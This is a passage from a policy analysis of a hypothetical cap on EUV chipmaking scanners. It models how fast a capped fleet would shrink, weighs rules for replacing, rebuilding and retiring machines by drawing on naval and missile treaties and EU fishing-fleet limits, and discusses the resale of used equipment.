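ASML's power over service prices could even cause some retirements. If it charged every owner the same high price, owners could retire the scanners that print the least valuable chips, and ASML could still earn more in total. Separate prices for different owners, or a regulated price, would avoid this.

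Under the American programme New Source Review, an old power plant could lose its exemption if a major modification increased its emissions. It was unclear which repairs counted as modifications, and Stavins argues that this led owners to avoid improvements and even some maintenance. A cap on new scanners would have the same effect if it counted a thorough overhaul as a new scanner. Owners would patch their machines instead of rebuilding them, and would lose some of them earlier.

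A cap would have a stronger effect on scanner retirements than Stavins's competitive model implies, because that model assumes successor machines earn no profit beyond their cost. Leading-edge chipmaking has few producers and high profits. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A newer scanner can therefore be worth much more to its owner than it costs, which gives chipmakers a strong incentive to replace old ones early. A cap would remove that incentive.

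### When an owner would still retire a scanner

Demand for chips could fall. In the invented example, if the scanner had no resale value and its space no other use, the value of its output would have to fall by more than 70 percent, from €50 million to below €15 million, before running it lost money. A slump in one product would rarely be enough, because the same scanner can print chips for others. The Decoder describes chipmakers shifting 3 nm capacity from smartphones to AI as demand for phones weakens. But SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, so if AI spending collapsed, phones could not easily absorb all the idle capacity.

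Even then, an owner would be reluctant to get rid of a scanner it could not replace. It could switch the machine off, stop paying for most of the upkeep and wait for demand to recover. A large chipmaker might also leave some scanners idle to keep chip prices high, but it would still have reason to preserve them.

A failed part could also end a scanner's use. Gruenspecht's condition for scrapping a car, which Stavins reproduces, applies here too. The owner scraps the machine if

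P − S < R

where P is its value in working order, S is its value as scrap and parts, and R is the cost of the repair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that new projection optics cost €80 million and the broken scanner would fetch €10 million for parts. If a working scanner is worth €60 million, the repair isn't worthwhile. At €215 million, it clearly is. But if nobody can supply the optics, no price will restore the machine.

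Scarcity can also raise S, because a broken scanner's stages and optics become more valuable when no factory is making new ones. If those parts could return two other idle scanners to work, the owner might earn more by taking the broken scanner apart than by repairing it. The number of working scanners would then rise by two, even though the recorded fleet would shrink by one.

Finally, an owner might retire a scanner to use its space for something else. The most likely replacement is a new EUV scanner, which the cap would rule out. A chipmaker could replace an older scanner with a newer second-hand one, but the older one would still be valuable to somebody else. It could also use the space for chip packaging or other equipment, but these are unlikely to earn more than the scanner while EUV capacity is scarce and cleanrooms are not capped. Chipmakers can build more floor space, as TSMC is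 doing with 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan alone, and this will usually be more profitable than removing a scanner they cannot replace with a new one.

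## Would a fleet with no new machines hold its size or shrink?

A capped fleet would almost certainly shrink, but perhaps very slowly. If ASML kept supplying parts and service, the 314 EUV scanners operating in mid-2026 would probably fall to between 255 and 305 within ten years. If ASML stopped, most would be out of service by then. Forecasts beyond ten years are much less certain because no EUV scanner is old yet.

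### The case that the fleet holds its size

Under a cap, owners would have little reason to retire a scanner by choice, so nearly all losses would be forced. These should be rare too, as long as someone can supply a replacement for each module that fails.

Owners could also afford to keep that supply going. At about $200 million each, 314 new scanners would cost around $63 billion. Spending $1 billion on redesigned electronics or a small production line for optics would be less than 2 percent of that. ASML and its customers have kept more than nine in ten PAS 5500s in use in some form, even though each is worth far less than an EUV scanner.

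### The case that it shrinks

A fleet that gets no new machines can't replace the ones it loses, so even rare failures add up. For 314 scanners to run for 20 years (6,280 machine-years) without a single loss, the loss rate would have to be below about 0.016 percent a year. That is roughly a twentieth of the rate that ASML's figures imply for its older machines.

Some failures will be impossible to repair at any price, for instance if projection optics fail after the last spare has been used. Owners can stockpile rare parts, but over several decades they are likely to misjudge which ones they will need.

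Both sides can agree that owners would try hard to save their scanners. They disagree about how many failures would be impossible to repair, and whether that number would rise as the machines aged.

### Three loss rates

If machines leave the fleet at a constant rate r throughout the year, instead of all at the end of it, a fleet of N machines shrinks after t years to

N × exp(−r × t)

When the rate is small, the result is almost the same as removing a fixed share of the scanners once a year. The table shows the formula's results for 314 scanners in three cases.

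| Case | Loss rate a year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV record | 0.35% | 309 | 303 | 293 |
| EUV record | 2% | 284 | 257 | 210 |
| Service ends (illustration) | 20% | 116 | 42 | 6 |

The first rate comes from ASML's claim that about 95 percent of the systems it has sold in 30 years are still in use. If sales were level over that time, then

(1 − exp(−30r)) ÷ 30r = 0.95

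which gives an r of about 0.35 percent. A rough check gives nearly the same answer: the average machine would be 15 years old, and losing 5 percent over 15 years is a third of a percent a year. If sales grew by 10 percent a year, the machines would be younger on average and the rate would be about 0.6 percent, leaving 296 scanners after ten years.

This rate includes DUV machines that owners chose to scrap, so it overstates how many were lost because they could not be kept running. But EUV has fewer donor machines to take parts from and fewer independent repairers, so the rate may still be too low for EUV scanners.

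The second rate is the number of EUV scanners retired, 26, divided by the total time that all EUV scanners have worked. Calculating that total requires knowing how many started work each year. ASML shipped 18 in 2018 and 26 in 2019, according to AnandTech (2020). *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021) reports that the company shipped 31 more in 2020, including its hundredth. That leaves about 25 shipped before 2018.

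heise online's *Lithography systems* puts sales in 2024 nine lower than in 2023, which implies 53 sales in 2023. If about 20 scanners started work in the first half of 2026, the remaining 75 of the 340 date from 2021 and 2022. That fits Wikipedia's *ASML Holding*, which puts total shipments at around 140 as of 2022.

| Start of use | Scanners | Average years to mid-2026 | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
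| Before 2018 | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| 2018 | 18 | 8 | 144 |
| 2019 | 26 | 7 | 182 |
| 2020 | 31 | 6 | 186 |
| 2021–2022 | 75 | 4.5 | 338 |
| 2023 | 53 | 3 | 159 |
| 2024 | 44 | 2 | 88 |
| 2025 | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| First half of 2026 | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Total | 340 | | 1,400 |

The total of 1,400 machine-years was calculated as if every scanner were still running. If the 26 retired ones stopped four years ago on average, the total is about 1,300, and the loss rate is 2 percent a year.

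This rate probably overstates the forced losses of production scanners, because most of the 26 may have been early development models. Almost the same number of scanners, about 25, date from before 2018. The match may be partly a coincidence. ASML says customers began ordering the production-ready NXE:3400 in batches in 2016, and some of those early deliveries probably still work.

Heavy use is unlikely to have worn out those early machines. The world's EUV scanners together took from 2013 until 2017 to process their first million wafers, as Cutress reported in *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (2019). A single NXE:3600D running non-stop at 160 wafers an hour would process that many in less than nine months. Owners more likely gave up the early models because better ones had arrived, which would not happen under a cap.

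If nearly all of the 26 were early models, the scanners delivered since 2018 have completed about 1,150 machine-years with hardly any retirements. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n machine-years, its true yearly rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Here that limit is about 0.26 percent, slightly less than the DUV rate. The first row of the table would then be the better forecast for the early years of a cap, but it would be of little use for later years because these scanners are less than four years old on average.

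The third rate, 20 percent a year, is invented to represent a fleet that has lost ASML's service. At that rate, half the scanners are gone in three and a half years. After a complete cut-off, the real decline would probably be less even. Few scanners would stop in the first months, while owners still had spare droplet generators and collectors, and then most would stop within a short time. The table's figure of 116 scanners after five years would therefore be far too high. A steady 20 percent fits a partial cut-off better, where some parts still arrive but not enough for every machine.

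Chip output can rise even while the number of scanners falls, because upgrades let installed machines process more wafers an hour. Jacobs reports in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that ASML is offering such upgrades. If every NXE:3800E went from 195 to 230 wafers an hour, chipmakers could lose 15 percent of those machines and still process about as many wafers.

### When the machines grow old together

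A constant loss rate means that a scanner is no more likely to fail at 25 years old than at five. That can't be right over long periods, because at 0.35 percent a year, half the fleet would still be running after 198 years. The problem is easy to overlook today because new deliveries keep the average age low. Under a cap, the average age would rise by almost a year every year.

The simplest correction is to let the loss rate start at a and rise by b each year. The fleet after t years is then

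N × exp(−(a × t + b × t² ÷ 2))

The starting rate in this example is 0.35 percent, as in the DUV record, and it rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, which is an invented figure.

| Loss rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 284 | 257 | 210 | 172 |
| Rising from 0.35% | 297 | 261 | 161 | 73 |

The fleet with the rising rate does slightly better for the first decade, and the two fleets are four scanners apart after ten years. By year 20, however, the rising rate has passed 6 percent and that fleet has 49 fewer scanners than the other. If a fleet held up well for its first decade under a cap, that would therefore be weak evidence about how it would do in the second.

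The rate may not rise this fast. When technicians replace modules at different times, a scanner becomes a mixture of old and new parts, and its failure rate tends to level off. The PAS 5500 record supports this. In 2023 the machines, or the cores inside them, were between 14 and 32 years old. If about 5 percent had gone by then, the average loss was only around 0.2 percent a year. ASML's figures are too rough to show whether the loss rate was rising towards the end.

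Obsolete electronics could raise the loss rate suddenly, because all scanners of the same design would lose their supply of a component at once. Whether the EUV fleet starts to shrink in its third decade may depend largely on whether someone pays to redesign the electronics in time, as ASML did for the PAS 5500.

### Taking machines apart to keep others running

The formulas so far count every unrepairable failure as the loss of a whole scanner. But a scanner with ruined optics may still have good stages and electronics, which other scanners can use.

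In a hypothetical decade, the fleet of 314 scanners has 30 failures of modules that nobody makes any more: 12 wafer stages, 10 sets of projection optics and 8 electronics cabinets, each in a different scanner. If owners never exchange parts, 30 scanners stop. If they exchange parts freely, the remaining 302 stages, 304 sets of optics and 306 cabinets are enough for 302 complete scanners. The fleet then loses only 12 scanners, the number of failures of its scarcest module.

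Exchanging parts helps most when failures are spread over several kinds of module. If all 30 failures were in the optics, exchanging parts would save no machines, because the fleet would have only 284 working sets of optics.

In practice, owners would save fewer machines than this, because modules from one model may not fit another. Many of the exchanges would also have to be between competitors, and a chipmaker may prefer to keep a broken scanner for its own spare parts.

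Tom's Hardware calls it impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts. That is probably true for an outsider, but owners would move modules between complete machines with ASML's help.

### Losing many scanners at once

A smooth curve also leaves out disasters that destroy many machines at once. EUV scanners are unusually exposed because few sites hold them. TSMC had 56 percent of the world's installed EUV scanners in 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. If its share were the same, it would have about 176 of the 314.

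TSMC's most advanced production lines are mainly in the Southern Taiwan Science Park and Kaohsiung, according to the research firm TrendForce, which cites Taiwan's Liberty Times. TSMC says in its annual report for 2024 that most of its plants are in areas prone to natural disasters.

Earthquakes have done little damage to EUV scanners so far. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that a strong earthquake in April 2024 had damaged a small number of its tools but none of its EUV machines. TSMC restored 70 percent of its equipment within ten hours and the rest by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce.

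TSMC booked losses of NT$5.3 billion after insurance from the January 2025 earthquake, compared with NT$3 billion in 2024. TrendForce passed on an estimate that about half the equipment at Fab 14, an older plant, was affected. The affected equipment was not necessarily damaged permanently, and TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage to its plants.

Even undamaged scanners may need ASML's help after an earthquake. Lithography machines take longer to return to work than other equipment because suppliers have to help recalibrate them, according to industry insiders in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake*. An earthquake in July 2026 forced TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, to shut down and recalibrate its equipment, as Chang and Ko report in *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue*. The plant was back to normal about a week later,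 according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). It makes 12 to 28 nm chips, which don't require EUV.

Stronger shaking has done much more harm. During Japan's 2011 earthquake, Toshiba measured a peak acceleration of 827 gal (about 0.8 g) at its Iwate plant. The shock damaged the positioning unit of its precision exposure equipment. This is the clearest documented case of an earthquake harming lithography machines. The earthquake also stopped production at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, for about 80 days, according to the industry association SEMI.

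In the April 2016 earthquake, the third-floor cleanroom of Sony's Kumamoto plant, designed for 900 gal, shook at 1,396 gal. The shaking toppled equipment and damaged walls, according to a Nikkei report in Image Sensors World's *Sony Kumamoto Fab after April 2016 Earthquake* (2017). The head of Sony's chip manufacturing feared at first that the company might have to leave the area. The Taiwanese record shows that EUV scanners can survive moderate shaking in well-prepared plants, but it doesn't show how they would fare in a cleanroom shaken far harder than it was designed for.

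Fires tend to be more local. A March 2021 fire at Renesas's Naka plant burned about 600 square metres, or 5 percent of one cleanroom floor, according to Converge Digest's *Fire at Renesas' Naka semiconductor fab halts production of 300mm wafers* (2021). Renesas first counted 11 damaged machines and later 23, Verdict reports. By the end of May the line had regained 88 percent of its capacity, and Renesas (2021) announced that it had procured all the equipment it needed to recover fully. Under a strict cap, a chipmaker that lost EUV scanners in a fire could not order new ones.

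A disaster at a supplier can threaten scanners everywhere. In January 2022, a fire at an ASML plant hit the area that makes wafer clamps for EUV machines, according to TechPowerUp. The fleet was growing then, and ASML had a strong commercial reason to restore production quickly. Under a cap, a similar fire could destroy the only remaining production line for a rarely needed part.

No chipmaker appears to have publicly reported losing an EUV scanner to an earthquake, fire or contamination, so there is no record from which to calculate the risk. A war over Taiwan would be a greater danger than any of these, and its likelihood can't be estimated from past accidents.

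An average rate describes this kind of loss badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 314 scanners are split equally among eight sites, about 39 at each, and that each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing all its scanners. The average loss is 0.1 percent of the fleet a year, or about a third of a scanner, which would hardly change the curves above. But over 20 years there is a 15 percent chance of losing at least one site. Losing a single site would remove as many scanners in a day as a steady loss of 2 percent a year removes in almost seven years.

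## What should count as retiring, rebuilding or replacing a scanner under a cap?

The forecasts for a capped fleet assume that nobody may replace a lost scanner. Negotiators could allow some replacement, and over a couple of decades their choice could affect chip output more than how long the machines last. If the aim is to hold capacity level, the best rule is probably to let owners install new scanners only up to the rated output of those they retire. Owners should be allowed to do so only after inspectors have seen the old scanner's projection optics destroyed or locked away.

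### Four rules for replacement

The strictest rule allows no replacement, so the fleet would shrink from 314 scanners to between 255 and 305 over ten years if service continues. Owners would concentrate on repairs and upgrades, and some might try to pass off a new scanner built from spare modules as a repaired old one. Inspectors would need a list of every scanner at the start and would have to check that no others appeared. Retiring a scanner would not entitle its owner to a new one, so the main reason to fake a retirement would be to hide a working scanner.

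A milder rule would allow replacement only after an accident. The fleet could then recover from fires and earthquakes but would still lose machines to wear. Owners would be tempted to describe wear as an accident, or to cause one. In the earlier invented example, a newer scanner would earn its owner an extra €10 million a year. Limiting the new scanner to the output of the lost one would remove much of that gain. Inspectors would have to establish the cause of each loss, largely from ASML's records. But ASML would make a sale each time the inspectors approved a replacement, so it should not be their only expert.

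The accident rule might also be hard to use. If scanners were lost at the DUV record's rate of 0.35 percent a year, a fleet of 314 would lose about one a year, and not every loss would be an accident. That would bring too few replacement orders to keep a production line open without a subsidy, so ASML might have to store some finished scanners before production ended.

If owners may install one new scanner for each one they retire, the count can stay at 314 for as long as ASML builds scanners. If each scanner lasts 20 years, owners would order about 16 a year, roughly a quarter of the number ASML plans to deliver in 2026. Those orders might keep a smaller production line going. Owners would be tempted to replace slow machines early with the fastest model on sale, and to trade in machines that do little useful work. For example, an owner could exchange an EXE:5000 research machine for the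 faster EXE:5200B. Some of the 26 decommissioned scanners may also still be in storage. Inspectors would have to confirm that each retired scanner was on the original list and could not return to service.

Under an output rule, owners may install new scanners only up to the rated output of those they retire. Capacity stays level, and the number of scanners falls as faster models replace slower ones. Owners would be tempted to overstate the old scanner's speed and understate the new one's. Inspectors would have to count scanners and measure their speed, and repeat the measurements because owners can upgrade scanners after installing them.

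### Counting scanners or counting wafers

Suppose an owner retires an NXE:3600D, which can process 160 wafers an hour, and installs an NXE:3800E, which can process 220. The number of scanners stays the same, but rated output rises by 37.5 percent. One-for-one replacement allows this. Under an output rule, an owner would have to retire eleven 3600Ds to install eight 3800Es:

11 × 160 = 8 × 220 = 1,760 wafers an hour

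The difference between the two rules grows as scanners get faster. The table applies both rules to a fleet of 314 scanners, treating each as an NXE:3600D for simplicity. The speeds come from the ASML roadmap that Tom's Hardware published, and those for models after the 3800E are targets.

| Model that replaces the whole fleet | Wafers an hour | Change in output, one for one | Scanners allowed at level output |
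|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E | 220 | +37.5% | 228 |
| NXE:3800F (2027–2028) | 260 | +62.5% | 193 |
| NXE:4200G (2030–2031) | 300 | +87.5% | 167 |
| NXE:4600 (about 2031 or later) | 400 | +150% | 125 |

One-for-one replacement could therefore raise capacity two and a half times without adding a scanner. A cap with that rule would slow the growth of chip production but not stop it.

Rated output is hard to define because published speeds for the same model can vary. For the 3800E, they range from 195 wafers an hour to 230, the figure that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, uses. The lowest figure is 22 percent faster than a 3600D, and the highest is 44 percent faster.

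Wafers per hour also doesn't measure how fine a pattern the scanner prints. The High NA EXE:5200B processes 175 wafers an hour, 20 percent fewer than the 3800E it might replace. But it can print in one exposure some patterns that take a standard EUV scanner two. On a layer like that, the 3800E completes about 110 wafers an hour, so the High NA machine completes 59 percent more. If the chip is too large for the High NA machine's smaller field, the machine has to stitch exposures together, which slows it to 135 wafers an hour, still 23 percent more than the 3800E.

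The speed also depends on how much light the resist needs. The figure of 175 is for a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre, and the scanner could run faster with a more sensitive resist. An output rule would therefore need a standard test with a fixed dose, number of exposures and kind of pattern.

### What happened when Europe capped engine power

The European Union applies an output rule to its fishing fleet. New capacity may enter only after at least as much has left, and engine power is one measure of capacity. The European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification* of engine power calls accurate figures essential to keeping each country's fleet below its ceiling. According to the *Study on the European Union's fishing fleet* (2026), published by the EU agency CINEA, the fleet's capacity has fallen but the fleet is still out of balance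 with the fish available.

Some of the recorded fall in capacity may not be real, because many boats have stronger engines than their documents state. A study for the Commission examined how 15 countries checked engines (Agence Europe, *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*, 2019). Inspectors tested 68 boats in 14 of those countries and found misreporting to be a "widespread phenomenon" (Irish Examiner, *EU states failing to monitor fishery engine power*). The Irish sailing magazine Afloat reports that only 11 of the 15 countries had a plan for sampling boats. Five had carried out checks only once between 2012 and 2014.

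Oceana, which campaigns for stricter fishing rules, alleges that 94 percent of the boats it analysed in the Spanish Mediterranean had fraudulent engines. Because of that stance and its partial reliance on interviews, the figure may not apply to the whole fleet. According to Oceana, owners falsified engine specifications and altered the limiters that hold an engine below its full power. Journalismfund Europe, which supports investigative reporting, points out that the official registers don't reveal this because they list only the certified power.

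A scanner cap could create the same problem. An owner with one 3600D might install a 3800E whose software limits it to 160 wafers an hour, then remove the limit. Or the owner might buy the right to another 60 wafers an hour from someone else. Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts* reports that Spanish boat owners already trade engine power, and that Oceana wants the government to regulate what it calls a speculative market.

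Scanners would be much easier to monitor than fishing boats, because there are only a few hundred of them and ASML could probably report how many wafers each one exposes. For boats, the European Commission issued guidance on continuous monitoring only in 2025, in *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices*. But Oceana (2025) also implicates engine manufacturers, installers and certifiers in the Spanish fraud. ASML earns money from the upgrades that an output rule would restrict, so inspectors should be able to read a scanner's logs without relying on ASML.

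### How the Washington Naval Treaty controlled replacement

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop a race to build battleships. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) barred new capital ships (the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers) except as replacements. A country could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement after 17. With some exceptions, none of them could start a new capital ship for ten years.

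The treaty also limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Under the treaty's schedule, the United States was to complete two 35,000-ton ships in 1934 and scrap the Florida, Utah and Wyoming, which totaled 69,650 tons. Two larger ships would replace three old ones, much as eight 3800Es would replace eleven 3600Ds.

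A country that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately, within the tonnage limits. But the new ship counted as one of the country's regular replacements, taken early, so the navy didn't gain an extra ship. A scanner cap could work the same way. An owner that replaced a burnt scanner after eight years would use up the replacement it would otherwise have been allowed after 20.

An age limit would also slow the growth of output without requiring anyone to measure it. If owners had to wait 20 years, they could not replace the first high-volume production scanners, from 2018, until 2038. But ASML might receive almost no orders for new scanners until 2038 and could lose the ability to build them.

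The treaty made an exception for aircraft carriers, which were a new kind of ship. It classed existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. Negotiators might treat early High NA scanners the same way. That would be reasonable if the replacement were another research machine, but a production machine would add to chip capacity.

The treaty achieved a great deal in the short term. The American scrapping list alone named 15 completed ships and 13 unfinished ones, although the United States converted two of the unfinished ships, the Lexington and Saratoga, into aircraft carriers under another exception. The long replacement schedule was never really tested, because the main naval powers postponed the replacements due from 1931, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice in 1934.

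The treaty required countries to tell each other the dates and dimensions of new ships but did not provide for inspections. In the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984), Senator James McClure accuses Japan and Italy of violating this treaty and its successor. He was building a case against the Soviet Union, so he is not a neutral source, but naval historians agree that several Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments declared. Tonnage and engine power are both weak measures because the owner knows the true figure and gains by understating it.

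### When does a rebuilt scanner become a new one?

Engineers can replace an EUV scanner's modules one at a time. An owner could therefore turn an old scanner into a new model without retiring it, unless the rules prevent this.

The simplest test is to count a scanner as the same machine for as long as it keeps its serial number. Inspectors can check the number in a minute, but an owner could replace everything except the plate it is printed on. Tying the number to the frame is better, because each scanner has one frame, which is large and hard to hide. However, the frame has little effect on how fast or finely the machine prints, so an owner could build what is effectively a new 3800E on an old frame, if the modules fit.

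It would be better to count scanners by their projection optics, because each working scanner needs one set and only Zeiss makes them. The cap should let an owner install another set if it hands over the old one, because treating any scanner with new optics as a new machine would forbid one of the most valuable repairs.

Another test would count a scanner as new once its owner has renewed more than a certain share of its parts, perhaps half by value. Collectors and droplet generators would have to be exempt, or routine maintenance would soon make every scanner count as new. An owner could still stay under the limit by renewing 40 percent now and 40 percent a few years later. If the rule added up all renewals since the start of the cap, well-maintained scanners would eventually count as new. Owners might then put off repairs, as American power companies did under New Source Review.

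Arms treaties have relied more on size and performance. Under the Washington treaty, navies could rebuild an old capital ship only to protect it against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons. They could not change its side armour, add main guns or fit larger ones, with some exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. A similar rule for scanners would allow any repair that kept the machine running, unless it also made the machine faster or more precise.

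ASML is already barred from improving the alignment accuracy of scanners installed in China or raising their speed by more than 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. A cap with this limit would have to measure each increase from the scanner's starting speed, because 20 successive gains of 1 percent compound to 22 percent.

SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement signed in 1979, shows how a percentage threshold can go wrong. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one new type of long-range missile each. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) differed from an existing one's by more than 5 percent, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, an article in the CIA's archive. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 its new type, then developed another missile, the SS-25, and described it as a modernised version of the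 SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called this an "unquestionable violation", and a Soviet spokesman denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. American intelligence thought the missile had too many improvements to be a modernisation. But Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* calls the definition imprecise and reports that some analysts thought the SS-25 might fit through a loophole. A 1986 Los Angeles Times article claims that most arms-control experts disputed the administration's charges of Soviet violations. A percentage doesn't settle an argument if the two sides disagree about the old machine's figures or how to measure them.

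START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, had a longer definition. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*, a missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages, a different type of propellant, or a launch weight or length that differed by at least 10 percent. It was also a new type if the diameter of its first stage changed by 5 percent, or if its throw-weight increased by 21 percent and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5 percent.

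A limit of 10 percent would suit scanners fairly well. It would let a 3600D reach 176 wafers an hour, enough for small gains from better parts. A 3800E that went from 195 to 230 would count as a new machine, because the increase is 18 percent. An owner could still make that upgrade under an output rule by giving up 35 wafers an hour elsewhere. Scanners would then be counted by their projection optics, and the speed and precision recorded at the start would be used to decide whether a scanner had become a different machine.

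### Proving that a scanner is gone

START I also set out how each side would prove that a weapon no longer existed. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996), inspectors confirmed the type of each mobile missile and read its unique identifier. The owner could first remove the guidance electronics and certain other parts. Inspectors then watched crews crush, cut up, burn or blow up the rest, and the missile counted towards the limit until the crews had finished. Crews had to cut a bomber's fuselage or a missile launcher's frame well away from the assembly joints, which made the pieces much harder to put back together.

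The two sides had fully implemented the treaty's limits by 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The limits allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. The later New START treaty made verification simpler and cheaper but kept detailed definitions, a shared database, notifications and inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). A scanner cap would need all four of these measures.

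Inspectors could follow a similar procedure for a scanner. They would check the frame and projection optics against the original list while the machine was still in place. Engineers would then remove the optics and the light source while the inspectors watched, and the inspectors would seal the optics and accompany them to a site outside the factory for destruction or storage. Under START, mobile missiles also went to special facilities for elimination. Chipmakers would have good reason to prefer an outside site, because it would limit the time that foreign inspectors spent among their production lines.

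Satellites could do little to verify that a scanner has been retired, because scanners stand indoors. Under START, satellites could check that missile silos had been destroyed because the silos had to stay open to view for 90 days afterward. Removing a whole scanner is still conspicuous, since an EXE:5200B fills 250 crates, according to Intel's figures in Tom's Hardware. A set of projection optics is much easier to hide. A lost connection to ASML would not prove that an owner had retired a scanner.

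Inspectors could also check the records of parts. If Zeiss reports every set of projection optics it makes, the numbers should balance:

sets made = sets in scanners + sets in storage + sets destroyed

If the two sides of the equation didn't match, inspectors would know that a set was missing or someone had made a mistake. The same check would work for wafer stages, but it would be less useful for collectors and droplet generators, which owners use up in large numbers.

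Under START, a country that judged it had lost a weapon by accident only had to notify the other side for the weapon to stop counting. That was probably unavoidable for a missile at the bottom of the sea. If a weapon was damaged beyond repair but not lost, the country still had to destroy it under the normal procedures. A scanner leaves a wreck even after a fire, so a cap could require an inspection of the wreck before allowing a replacement.

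Negotiators would also have to decide whether the old scanner must stop before the new one starts. The Washington treaty gave navies up to six months after the new ship's completion to disable the old one, and up to 18 months to scrap it. If owners replaced 5 percent of the scanners each year and ran the old and new ones together for six months, about eight extra scanners would be running at any time. The EU's rule for fishing boats avoids this overlap by requiring owners to withdraw the old capacity first. Under a similar rule, a chipmaker would lose production while ASML installed the new scanner. Stopping the old scanner when the new one passes its acceptance test would be a sensible compromise.

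### Destroy it, store it or use it for parts?

The replacement rule determines how strict the proof of retirement needs to be. If the cap allows no replacements, a scanner that returns from storage can only bring the fleet back towards its original size. Storage is then fairly harmless if inspectors know where the scanner is, and it gives the owner some insurance against a disaster. If owners can replace each scanner they retire, every stored scanner could later add to the fleet. At 16 replacements a year, owners could have 160 scanners in storage after a decade, enough to increase the fleet by half.

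A country that wanted to bring stored scanners back into use would need time. According to Intel, assembling an EXE:5200B takes 250 engineers six months. The Netherlands could also refuse to let ASML help. But these obstacles would be weaker if the Netherlands had left the agreement, or if chipmakers' own engineers had learned to do the work. The owner of a stored scanner should therefore not be allowed a replacement while it still has the scanner's projection optics.

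Destroying the whole scanner would be the safest option but would waste parts that other owners need. Under START, an owner could keep a missile truck for other work after removing its launching equipment and cutting at least 0.78 metres off its chassis, and a submarine could return to service without its missile section. Inspectors could likewise have a scanner's optics destroyed and release the stages, electronics and vacuum pumps as spare parts. They could release the light source too, because one used source could not keep an undeclared scanner running for long.

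A retired scanner's projection optics might be the only set that could save a damaged scanner of the same model, so inspectors could keep such sets in a sealed store and release one only when an owner hands in a ruined set of the same type. These exchanges would never increase the number of sets in use, and they could keep a scanner working that would otherwise be lost. The store would be valuable to any country planning to break the agreement, so it should be in a country with no EUV scanners.

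## How should the resale and relocation of used scanners be treated?

A resold scanner stays in the fleet, so resale alone doesn't raise the number of machines under a cap. But resale can move capacity to another company or country and return idle machines to production, and parts can go missing in the process. It is probably best to let owners sell and move scanners with prior approval, within a ceiling for each country, and to control the projection optics as strictly as a whole machine. These controls would be far stricter than those on the market in used DUV scanners.

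### How used DUV scanners change hands

Some chipmakers sell machines to each other, sometimes through a bank, as Micron did with its PAS 5500. Others sell machines back to ASML for refurbishment, but ASML resold only 27 systems in 2025, and independent dealers handle far more equipment. The South Korean dealer SurplusGLOBAL has traded more than 60,000 used chipmaking tools of all kinds in 26 years, or about 2,300 a year, according to Digital Today's *SurplusGlobal unveils SemiMarket at SEMICON Korea 2026*. Scanners are probably a small share of that total.

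Owners and their creditors also use auctions. International banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, according to sources in Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). In CubeSoft's *SurplusGLOBAL’s SemiMarket Attracts More Than 40 Global Buyers*, the dealer SurplusGLOBAL claims that its first online auction drew bidders from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and raised prices about 70 percent above those of traditional sales. The auction was for tools used in later stages of production, not scanners, and the dealer was advertising its own service. But a bank that had seized a scanner would have the same reason to seek as many bidders as possible.

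Dealers increasingly dismantle machines and sell the parts. SurplusGLOBAL had dismantled about 60 tools by February 2026 and planned to dismantle another 200 to 300 that year, according to Utusan Malaysia's *SurplusGLOBAL Builds on SEMICON KOREA 2026 Success, Upgrades SemiMarket* (2026). The company says demand is spreading to tools for 300 mm wafers made before 2010. SEMI reports that the company's website groups parts by the machine they came from, so engineers can search for parts that fit a particular model. This trade keeps old factories running, but it can also spread one machine's parts among dozens of buyers, which would make it hard to account for every scanner.

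### Used equipment and Chinese buyers

South Korean chipmakers used to sell outdated equipment to dealers in packages, and the largest demand came from China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness*. Chinese companies learned to modify these machines to make advanced chips as well as simple ones.

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling used machines. Three equipment traders told the newspaper that the companies had been storing them in warehouses since 2022, Mobile World Live reports. One source said the companies feared trouble with the US government if the machines reached China. Another said some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia, which is under Western sanctions.

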